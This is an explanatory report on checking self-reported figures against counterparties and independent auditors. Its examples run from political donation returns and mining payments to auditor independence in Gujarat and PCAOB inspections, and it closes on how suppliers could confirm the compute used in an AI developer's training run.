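| Party named the wrong source | 5 donations | The parties corrected their returns |
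| Donor named the wrong branch of the party | 10 donors | Donors had corrected their returns or were doing so |
| The two sides classified a payment differently, or a party did not classify it | 144 transactions | All but one party replied to the commission's main questions |

These add up to about 174 discrepancies, or 2% of the transactions. Only about 15 of them were donations that one side had left out altogether.

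In 135 of the 144 classification disputes, the donor called the payment a donation and the party called it an "other receipt". The parties held that a payment was not a donation if they provided a service in return and charged sales tax on it. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a table at a party's fundraising dinner. Under Australian electoral law, a payment is a gift if the payer gets nothing or too little in return, so the correct classification depends on what the dinner was worth. Both sides agree that the company paid $20,000, but if the party lists it as an "other receipt", a journalist who adds up the donations in the party's return will miss it.

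Returns can also differ when everyone has followed the rules. If a donor gives a party $8,000 in September and another $8,000 in March, the donor has to declare $16,000, but the party doesn't have to itemise either gift because each is below the threshold. The official told the committee that the two sets of returns could therefore never match fully.

A more serious weakness is that the commission finds out about many donors from the parties. When it processes a party's return, it writes to the donors named there to tell them that they must file too. If the party leaves a donor out, the donor gets no letter. In 2011–12, twelve donors reported gifts that the party had omitted, so the check can still work, but if neither side reports a gift, the commission has nothing to compare.

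### The national auditor's criticism

The Australian National Audit Office examined how the commission ran the scheme from 2015–16 to 2018–19. According to its report, *Administration of Financial Disclosure Requirements under the Commonwealth Electoral Act* (2020), the commission still matched donors' returns with parties' returns by hand and had found 496 discrepancies over the first three years. Under-reporting came to about $2.3 million and over-reporting to $1.2 million, and 17 cases were still unresolved in June 2020.

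Beyond this, the commission did not compare the figures with other data, such as donors' published accounts or the financial statements that charities and trade unions file with their own regulators. It relied instead on detailed reviews of selected returns, but over five years it failed to complete 58 of the 168 reviews it planned. It never reviewed a return that declared no money, although someone hiding a donation might well file one.

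ANAO also compared parties' declarations with the commission's own payment records, a check the commission could have made itself. The commission pays public money to parties that win enough votes, so it knows exactly what it paid each party. After the 2016 election, 21 parties received enough that they needed to itemise the payment, but nine of them left it out. The Jacqui Lambie Network, for instance, declared total receipts of $2,750 in a year when it had received $73,963 from the commission.

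This resembles the experiments in which researchers sent customers wrong balances, because the checker already knew the right answer. The parties had little reason to hide the money, so the omissions were probably careless. The failure rate was 43% by number, but the missing payments totalled only $325,340 out of $62 million because the large parties reported correctly. The commission had noticed six of the nine omissions by April 2018, and those parties corrected their returns.

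The commission rejected ANAO's verdict that its management was only "partially effective". It pointed out that it had obtained 98.9% of annual returns and 99.6% of election returns. It said it had found no wilful or large-scale breaches, and that almost all errors were administrative mistakes or misunderstandings, which the participants corrected. It also complained that ANAO had done the audit before recent changes to the law could take effect. ANAO answered that 78% of the returns the commission reviewed had needed amendment.

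Neither side's percentage measures how much money went undeclared. The commission's 98.9% covers people and organisations that it knew should file, and ANAO had criticised it for doing too little to find others. ANAO's 78% comes from reviews that the commission mostly aimed at riskier returns, and an amendment may correct something trivial. The commission may be right that most errors are innocent, but its failure to find deliberate concealment is weak evidence because it did so little to look for it.

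### Payments for oil, gas and minerals

Mining and oil companies pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and fees, and citizens of some countries have had little idea how much. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which more than 50 countries have joined, set out to change this by having both companies and governments report the payments.

A national committee of officials, companies and civil society groups first decides which companies and payments are large enough to include. It hires an outside firm, known as the independent administrator, which usually sends reporting forms to the companies and the government agencies. Senior staff on each side sign to confirm their figures are accurate and complete. The administrator compares the two sets of figures, asks for receipts or other records where they differ, and publishes the results along with any differences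 it could not explain.

Suppose a copper company reports paying $12 million in royalties and $8 million in income tax, while the government reports receiving $11 million and $9 million. The totals agree, and the administrator finds that a clerk recorded $1 million under the wrong heading. If the government had reported only $11 million and $8 million, the administrator would have to find out whether the missing $1 million was in transit, had gone to another agency, or had never reached the treasury.

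In *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports*, Ravat (2019) examined 30 reports for the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). Many discrepancies were for relatively minor amounts and came from clerical errors, timing or classification, and substantive problems were very rare. Administrators often checked 20 to 30 kinds of payment for each of 50 to 100 companies, and reconciling the smallest payments could cost more than the payments themselves. Hiring an administrator cost about $100,000 to $125,000 per report, and reports typically came out about 18 months after the end of the financial year.

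Administrators compared the figures that the two sides submitted, and they stated in almost every report that they had not carried out an audit and gave no assurance. Ravat still found an "almost universal misperception" among readers that the administrator had vouched for the data.

Matching figures do not show that the company paid what it owed, though many readers also assumed they did. If a contract requires a 5% royalty on $400 million of copper, the company owes $20 million. If it pays $12 million and both sides report that amount, the figures match. Only someone who compares the payment with the contract and the amount of copper sold will find the missing $8 million. A bribe paid to an official's private account will not show up either, since neither side will report it.

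Ravat considered the procedures broadly adequate, with caveats, but questioned whether countries should keep paying for them every year. He proposed letting some countries publish the government's figures alone, with the state auditor signing them off. Electronic tax systems often record a payment and its receipt as a single entry, so there may no longer be two records to compare.

That would save money, but the published figures would then depend on the government's own systems and auditors. The comparison is most valuable where those systems and auditors are weak. Ravat noted that in a few such countries no single agency seemed to have all the data, and the administrator's work may have filled the gap. A run of matching reports doesn't prove that the comparison is unnecessary, since it may be deterring false reports. A cheaper compromise would be to check the largest payments every year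 and a random sample of the rest.

### Doctors and the companies that pay them

Medical journals ask authors to declare payments from companies that might influence their work. In the United States, drug and device makers must separately report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Anyone can therefore look up an author who has declared no conflicts of interest. Researchers who have done this systematically have found many undeclared payments.

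The main objection to checking authors' disclosures against companies' payment records is that the two follow different rules. Companies have to report even modest meals, while a journal may ask only about payments relevant to the article or made in a particular period. Suppose a cardiologist writes about a heart drug after receiving $20,000 in consulting fees from its manufacturer and an $80 dinner from a company that makes artificial knees. Leaving out the consulting fees would be a serious omission, but the journal's rules may not have required the author to mention the dinner. A study that counts every unmatched payment would count both omissions equally.

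To make a fair comparison, researchers would first check which payments in the database the journal's question covered. They would then report the omitted payments by size, since a study can find that most authors omitted something even if few omitted anything important. They also have to make sure that they have the right doctor and that the company's entry is correct, because when the two records differ, the company may have made the mistake.

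### OpenAI's subpoenas

Open Payments has no equivalent for most campaign groups. American charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names, so a group can deny that someone funds it and outsiders have no way to check.

OpenAI tried to check such denials through a court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Several nonprofits also criticised the move, and OpenAI suspected that Musk might be behind these groups. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven of them for evidence, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

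The subpoenas covered much more than Musk. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, had to name all its funders and say when and how much each had given, as Field reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025). OpenAI also wanted every document the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure. It asked Encode, a three-person policy group, for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. The San Francisco Foundation also had to answer questions about Mark Zuckerberg and Meta.

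Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, denied any link with Musk. *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, in The Decoder, quotes him as writing: "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money and would have told OpenAI so if asked. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, could not have said it had never taken Musk's money, because he gave it $10 million in 2015.

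One of OpenAI's leads seems to have been a coincidence. The chair of another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and Musk runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. As of October 2025, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted from the Midas Project, so his denial was still largely untested.

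OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in competitors. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit by filing a brief against the restructuring, and that the other groups also seemed to oppose it and might have Musk's backing. OpenAI has since accused Musk of running a smear campaign against it with the help of intermediaries.

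The nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Calvin said OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext, and Johnston suggested it might want to bury its critics in paperwork while state officials decided whether to approve the restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he struggled to see how the funding question was relevant to the case. A judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into some of Musk's dealings said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

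The groups faced costs and risks even if they had nothing to hide. Without free legal help, Encode would have spent thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute. His files also contained confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, which he would have had to give OpenAI to comply fully.

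OpenAI's question was reasonable, because readers of a campaign group's report may want to know if a competitor paid for it. But the requests about legislation and private conversations would have done little to answer it. A narrower demand for records of payments from Musk, his companies and his foundations would have tested the same suspicion with much less burden.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk's accounts of his donations to OpenAI show that donors can also get the amount wrong. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had given it about $100 million. By January 2026, before the trial, his lawyers had put his seed funding at $38 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*.

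The lower figure is more credible because Musk's lawyers had good reason to count every dollar. They sought $79 billion to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that his money entitled him to a share of OpenAI's value, so a larger contribution would have supported a larger claim. Musk may have been counting non-cash help in 2023, but otherwise his public figure was too high, at more than two and a half times the lower one.

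OpenAI was also in a good position to challenge Musk's figure for his donations, since it had received the money and had an interest in making the gifts look small. Any figure that both sides accepted would be more credible because their interests were opposed, like those of buyers and sellers under a value-added tax. The jury found against Musk in 2026, and OpenAI reports that the court has affirmed the verdict, but this does not in itself mean that his figure was wrong.

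### What one donor's denial can settle

Suppose Musk swore that he had never given money to Encode. If true, his statement would rule out a direct gift. Encode could still have received money from his foundation, one of his companies, or a friend he later repaid. It could also have received money from the owner of another AI company, and Musk might not know about it.

Careful wording would close some of these gaps. Musk could swear that neither he nor any organisation he controlled had given Encode money, goods or services, and that he had not asked or paid anyone else to do so. That wording would make it much harder for him to mislead with a literally true answer, as the businessman in *Bronston* did. But his statement would not cover other donors, so it could not support a claim by Encode that no competitor of OpenAI funded it.

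To support that broader claim, a checker needs to start from the group's total income. Johnston pointed out that the Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. Any secret gift that passed through its accounts that year must have been smaller than this. If the total were $74,000 and identified donors confirmed gifts of $70,000, at most $4,000 could have come from anyone else. The group reports the total itself, so the checker should compare it with statements obtained directly from the bank. Even then, a backer could bypass the group's accounts by paying a campaigner's salary or legal bills directly.

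Intermediaries are harder to deal with, because everyone can answer honestly and still leave the real donor hidden. Suppose a businessman gives $1 million to a charitable fund, which then gives $1 million to a campaign group. The group truthfully names the fund as its donor, the fund confirms the gift, and the businessman can swear that he has never given the group anything. To find him, the checker has to ask the fund where it got the money. If ten people each gave the fund $1 million, there may be no way to say whose money the group received, unless one of them asked for the money to go to that group.

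Australian law requires donors to political parties to report both their donations and any large gifts they received in order to make them. The second requirement depends on the purpose of the earlier gift, which is harder to prove than a payment. If a candidate receives a large gift from a trust, the return must also name the trustees, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Election Funding and Disclosure Report Federal Election 2022* (2023). Trustees manage the money but may not have supplied it.

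OpenAI has also used an intermediary, a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety organisations to endorse a set of policy proposals. Organisers told the San Francisco Standard that they had not known OpenAI had founded and funded the coalition, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* their work. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out. Any of the organisations could have truthfully denied receiving money from OpenAI, but the denial would not have revealed who was behind the campaign.

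### Checking donors without publishing their names

Many donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who supports a group that criticises their employer may fear losing their job, and a donor to an unpopular cause may fear harassment. Honest groups also refuse to publish their donor lists, so a refusal is weak evidence that a group is hiding a particular person. A group has even more reason to refuse when the person asking is a political opponent.

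A group could instead let an independent accountant see its donor list and bank records. The accountant would look for a short list of names agreed in advance, such as Musk, his companies and his foundations, and would publish only whether any of them appeared and for what period. OpenAI would get an answer to its question about Musk without learning who else supported its critics.

The accountant would also have to be free to contact some donors. Otherwise a group could record a payment under a false name, or list a fund without explaining whose money the fund was passing on. Donors promised anonymity might object to being contacted, so the group would need to get their permission when it accepted the gift. If a fund would not tell the accountant who had supplied its money, the accountant could report how much of the group's income could not be traced to its source.

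## How reliable are auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit?

A company picks its auditor, pays for the audit, and can hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the result. An accountant who examined a campaign group's donor list would probably also be paid by that group. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited often reported polluting factories as clean. The same audit firms were much more accurate when the factories no longer chose or paid them. Auditors of large listed companies have more to lose from a false report, but the available figures don't show how often they approve false accounts.

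### What honesty can cost an auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for eight more years. If refusing to approve false accounts brings a 50% chance of losing the client, refusing costs the auditor $800,000 on average. Suppose also that false accounts have a one-in-three chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost an auditor who approved them $2 million in damages and lost business. Approving them then costs about $670,000 on average, so an auditor who cares only about money will approve. If an outside body chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee, the auditor would lose nothing by refusing.

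Auditors can also help a client without lying outright, by accepting a weak explanation or doing fewer tests. A client that only wants a clean report won't object to a less thorough audit. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial even if they try.

American law tries to reduce the problem at listed companies by requiring the audit committee, rather than the managers, to hire the auditor. But the committee's members are directors of the same company, and they may also prefer to avoid bad news.

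### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report the readings.

The court's safeguards required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and allowed it to strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

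Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
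- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

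Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare audits under both systems with independent readings from the same factories.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

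The next table covers all the pollutants and gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Engineers' readings | Auditors' readings | False reports of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit, but far fewer than before.

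Reported pollution levels also became more accurate. Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers'. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The new system narrowed that gap by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which is 50% to 70% of the under-reporting. Duflo and colleagues describe this as readings "50% to 70% higher", but the readings themselves did not rise by that much.

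About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

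The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories were far above them. Readings for one measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories that did not send their water for further treatment, against a limit of 30. A factory could therefore reduce its pollution a lot and still break the law. It had good reason to reduce it anyway, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

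### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the new system as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment, central payment or backchecks would have achieved alone.

The bonuses began a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported readings at factories under the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Nothing similar happened at the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

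The evidence for backchecks is weaker. By the end of the experiment, some audit firms worked under both systems. When the engineers had recently checked one of a firm's readings at a factory that hired its own auditor, the firm became more accurate at other such factories, perhaps because it realised that the engineers might check those too.

Firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the difference must come mostly from the terms on which they worked. This comparison helps to rule out the explanations that better auditors volunteered for the new system or that the extra income made auditors more conscientious generally.

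Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. Auditors who got a higher fee without any checks could keep it or share it with the factory. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. And if factories still chose their auditors, the auditors would weigh the risk of a backcheck against the business that a lenient reputation attracts.

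Even a low rate of checking can be a serious threat to an auditor with many clients. If an auditor invents a reading at each of ten factories, and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that the engineers check at least one is 89%. A single factory that bribes its auditor still has an 80% chance of escaping a backcheck, so the threat works mainly because the auditor fears losing future work.

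### Would it work outside Gujarat?

The Gujarat audits were unusually bad before the reform, so a similar reform elsewhere would probably have a smaller effect. Pollution is also easy to check, because a second person can measure the same chimney a few days later. Re-auditing a multinational's accounts would cost far more, and many entries, such as the value of a brand, are judgements on which two honest auditors could disagree.

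The conflict of interest seems to matter in other industries. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

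Clothing and electronics brands often rely on auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, or when the team was all male.

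These comparisons rely on audit reports alone, with nothing like the Gujarat backchecks to establish the truth. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay, and an auditor may find less on a second visit because the factory has fixed what was wrong. Still, the results suggest that changing who pays would not solve the whole problem, because an audit team's training and familiarity with the factory also seem to affect what it reports.

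### What inspectors find in American company audits

The PCAOB's own inspectors check the work of company auditors, every year for firms with at least 100 listed clients and at least once every three years for the rest. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor approved the accounts, or the company's financial controls, without enough good evidence.

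*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms, published on 13 August 2026. The years are when the inspections took place.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
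| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate for all inspected firms was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The PCAOB reports separately on audits of brokerage firms, and it found faults in 66% of those it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

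Accounts can be accurate even when the audit of them was deficient. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common deficiencies were in testing estimates and the data or reports on which the auditor relied. For example, an auditor might use a client's list of unpaid invoices without checking that it was complete, and so have no good reason to trust the list even if it was accurate.

An audit in which inspectors find no deficiency can also have missed a fraud. Inspectors look at selected parts of an audit, and at EY they reviewed the work on revenue in only 42 of the 64 audits. They judge whether the auditor did enough work, so if a bank employee lied in a confirmation, the auditor's file may still show no deficiency. The Gujarat engineers, by contrast, measured the pollution again and could tell whether the auditor's figure was right.

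The rates are also a poor guide to audits in general, because the PCAOB selects most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions that findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The center represents audit firms, which have an interest in playing down bad results, but the caution is correct and applies equally to good results.

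### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors relax?

The fall to 8% has attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the recent trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. In the previous 18 months or so, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The PCAOB also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after giving all four the same date the year before. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed.

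The author concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The drop also looks less strange because it partly reverses an earlier rise. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

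Audit regulators around the world reported a slight increase in problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Their survey covers the international networks that the large American firms belong to. The increase counts against the idea that the networks found a better way to audit and used it everywhere. It doesn't prove that the American results are wrong, because firms in other countries have different staff and inspectors.

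All six firms work for clients that choose and pay them, so the fee arrangement alone can't explain why one firm's rate is 5% and another's is 34%. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar audits with and without the arrangement, as the Gujarat study did.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A company that stores its customers' data online often has to show them that it keeps the data safe. In the United States, it usually does this with a SOC 2 report. The company describes its systems and states that its safeguards meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It hires an accounting firm to examine these claims and give an opinion on them.

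A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a company says that it cancels former employees' passwords within a day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might check when access ended for a sample of people who left. Neither type guarantees that nobody has broken into the system. The company decides which of its products the report covers and whether to include topics beyond security, such as privacy, so a customer has to read more than the auditor's opinion.

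The incentives resemble those in Gujarat. The company may need the report quickly to win a contract, and it gains little from an auditor who finds problems. The customer who relies on the report neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of producing fake evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them, and using audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the accusations also included near-identical reports for different clients, and several clients said they were moving to competitors.

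Delve denies the allegations. It first attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates. In April its founders called the accusations a smear campaign by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken internal data. They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. They also admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered all customers free new audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that one founder described this as "parting ways".

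The allegations are unproven, and similar wording is weak evidence for them, because many companies use the same safeguards and honest auditors also work from templates. But templates would not explain it if Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, to see which tests they did and when. The investigator could then repeat some of those tests on the clients' systems.

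### The case for letting clients choose

Supporters of the present system argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. A company with honest accounts wants lenders and investors to believe them, so it should be willing to pay extra for an auditor known to be strict. This works only if the report's readers care about its accuracy and can tell good auditors from bad ones. In Gujarat the main reader was a regulator that had stopped taking the reports seriously. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

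The Big Four's lower deficiency rates are consistent with the argument that large audit firms are more careful because they have more reputation to protect. But these firms also have more money for training and specialists, which could also explain the lower rates. Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that clients will abandon a disgraced auditor, but the prospect of losing them did not prevent the firm's bad audits. Reputations can also be slow to reflect the quality of a firm's work, partly because the PCAOB has to keep its disciplinary cases secret until they are over, as Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains.

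The risk of being sued by investors who lose money also gives auditors a reason to be careful, but these lawsuits may be hard to win, as investors who sued Deloitte over Longtop found. Auditors who worry about being sued may also focus on keeping records they can defend, even when that doesn't help them find fraud.

One argument for letting a company choose its auditor is that it will be more open with an auditor it trusts, and that an outsider assigned by an authority would waste time learning the business. The Gujarat factories offer a partial test. In the first year, 70% of factories with an assigned auditor submitted a report, compared with 74% of those that chose their own. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so assigning the auditor did not noticeably discourage factories from submitting reports. But these factories were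 legally required to submit a report, and the auditors needed only about three days a year on site. A company that had volunteered for an audit might well refuse to open its files to an assigned auditor.

### Ways to make auditors less dependent

Paying auditors from a common fund stops a client from withholding the fee, but someone has to set the amount. If it is too low, auditors will skip work, as they seem to have done in Gujarat. It is simpler to have the audit's reader pay, as when a clothing brand pays for an audit of its supplier. But the brand may not want to hear bad news either if it needs the goods next month. Another partial remedy is to collect the fee before the result is known, which credit rating agencies agreed to do in 2008 in a deal with New York's attorney general.

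Random assignment goes further, because auditors no longer gain clients by being known as lenient. It suits simple, frequent audits that many firms are qualified to do. It would be harder to use for a global bank, because only a few firms are large enough to audit one, and some of those may already sell it other services. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, so that they don't have to learn a new client's books every year.

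Compulsory rotation is more common. The European Union generally limits a listed company to ten years with the same audit firm, although member states can allow extensions. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation in the United States in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation reduces the value of keeping a particular client and brings in an auditor less attached to earlier decisions. The factory study gives rotation some support, since returning auditors reported fewer violations. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. Rotation did little there because factories also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

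The most direct way to check an auditor's accuracy is to repeat a sample of the work. This also makes it possible to pay bonuses for accuracy, and it could work for any claim that a second person can measure cheaply, including some of the tests in a SOC 2 report. The checkers must themselves be independent. Duflo and colleagues warn that the Gujarat results might fade over a longer period if the engineers doing the checks began to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought benefits of $7,300.

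An inspectorate such as the PCAOB can check audits that are too large to repeat, and its published reports help clients and investors judge auditors. Proposals to accredit the auditors of AI developers follow similar reasoning. An inspectorate depends on a government willing to fund it and not to interfere with its findings. If outsiders suspect that a regulator has softened its reports, the audited companies' audit committees are best placed to find out, because the PCAOB allows audit firms to show them the confidential findings. A committee can ask its auditor for the draft inspection report and compare it with the published one.

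## What could a developer's partners confirm about an AI training run?

Even an independent auditor needs evidence from someone other than the client. An AI developer's suppliers could confirm how many chips it used and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. They know much less about what the chips were doing. No supplier can rule out another large run by the developer, because that would require a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips.

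### Six claims about a training run

A developer that describes a training run is likely to make most of these claims:

- The run took a certain amount of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).
- It used chips of a certain type.
- It took place between certain dates.
- The developer trained the model on certain data.
- The developer used a certain method, for instance starting from scratch rather than from another company's model.
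- The developer carried out no other large run in the same period.

The amount of computation matters because many proposed rules would apply only to large runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban runs above a fixed size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

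| Counterparty | What it could confirm | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The type and number of chips it sold, the date and the first buyer | Resale, later location and use |
| Cloud provider | The type and number of chips rented, the dates, and often how hard they worked | The purpose of the work, the source of the data, and chips the customer has elsewhere |
| Electricity supplier | How much power a site drew, and when | Which chips drew it, and what they were doing |
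| Data vendor | What data it sold, and when | Whether the developer used the data, and what else it used |
| Staff | The method, data and purpose of the runs they worked on | Projects that colleagues kept from them |

Only the staff are likely to know about the method, or about a run that the developer has not declared, and they depend on the developer for their pay. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but unclear in their effect, which depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Whether staff exposed false wage reports also depended on these two things.

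### What a cloud provider's bill can show

Suppose a cloud provider confirms that a developer rented 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for turning such records into an amount of computation:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% is an ordinary figure for a large run. There are about 4.67 million seconds in 54 days, which gives:

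989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 4.67 × 10⁶ × 16,384 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer, however, declares a run of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Utilisation | Computation over 54 days |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100% | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The bill would be the same in three cases. The declaration could be true if the chips averaged only 13% of their peak, perhaps because of repeated breakdowns. It could also be true if they ran at 40% of peak but spent only a third of their time on this run, and the rest on experiments or on answering users' questions. Or the developer may have declared only a third of the run.

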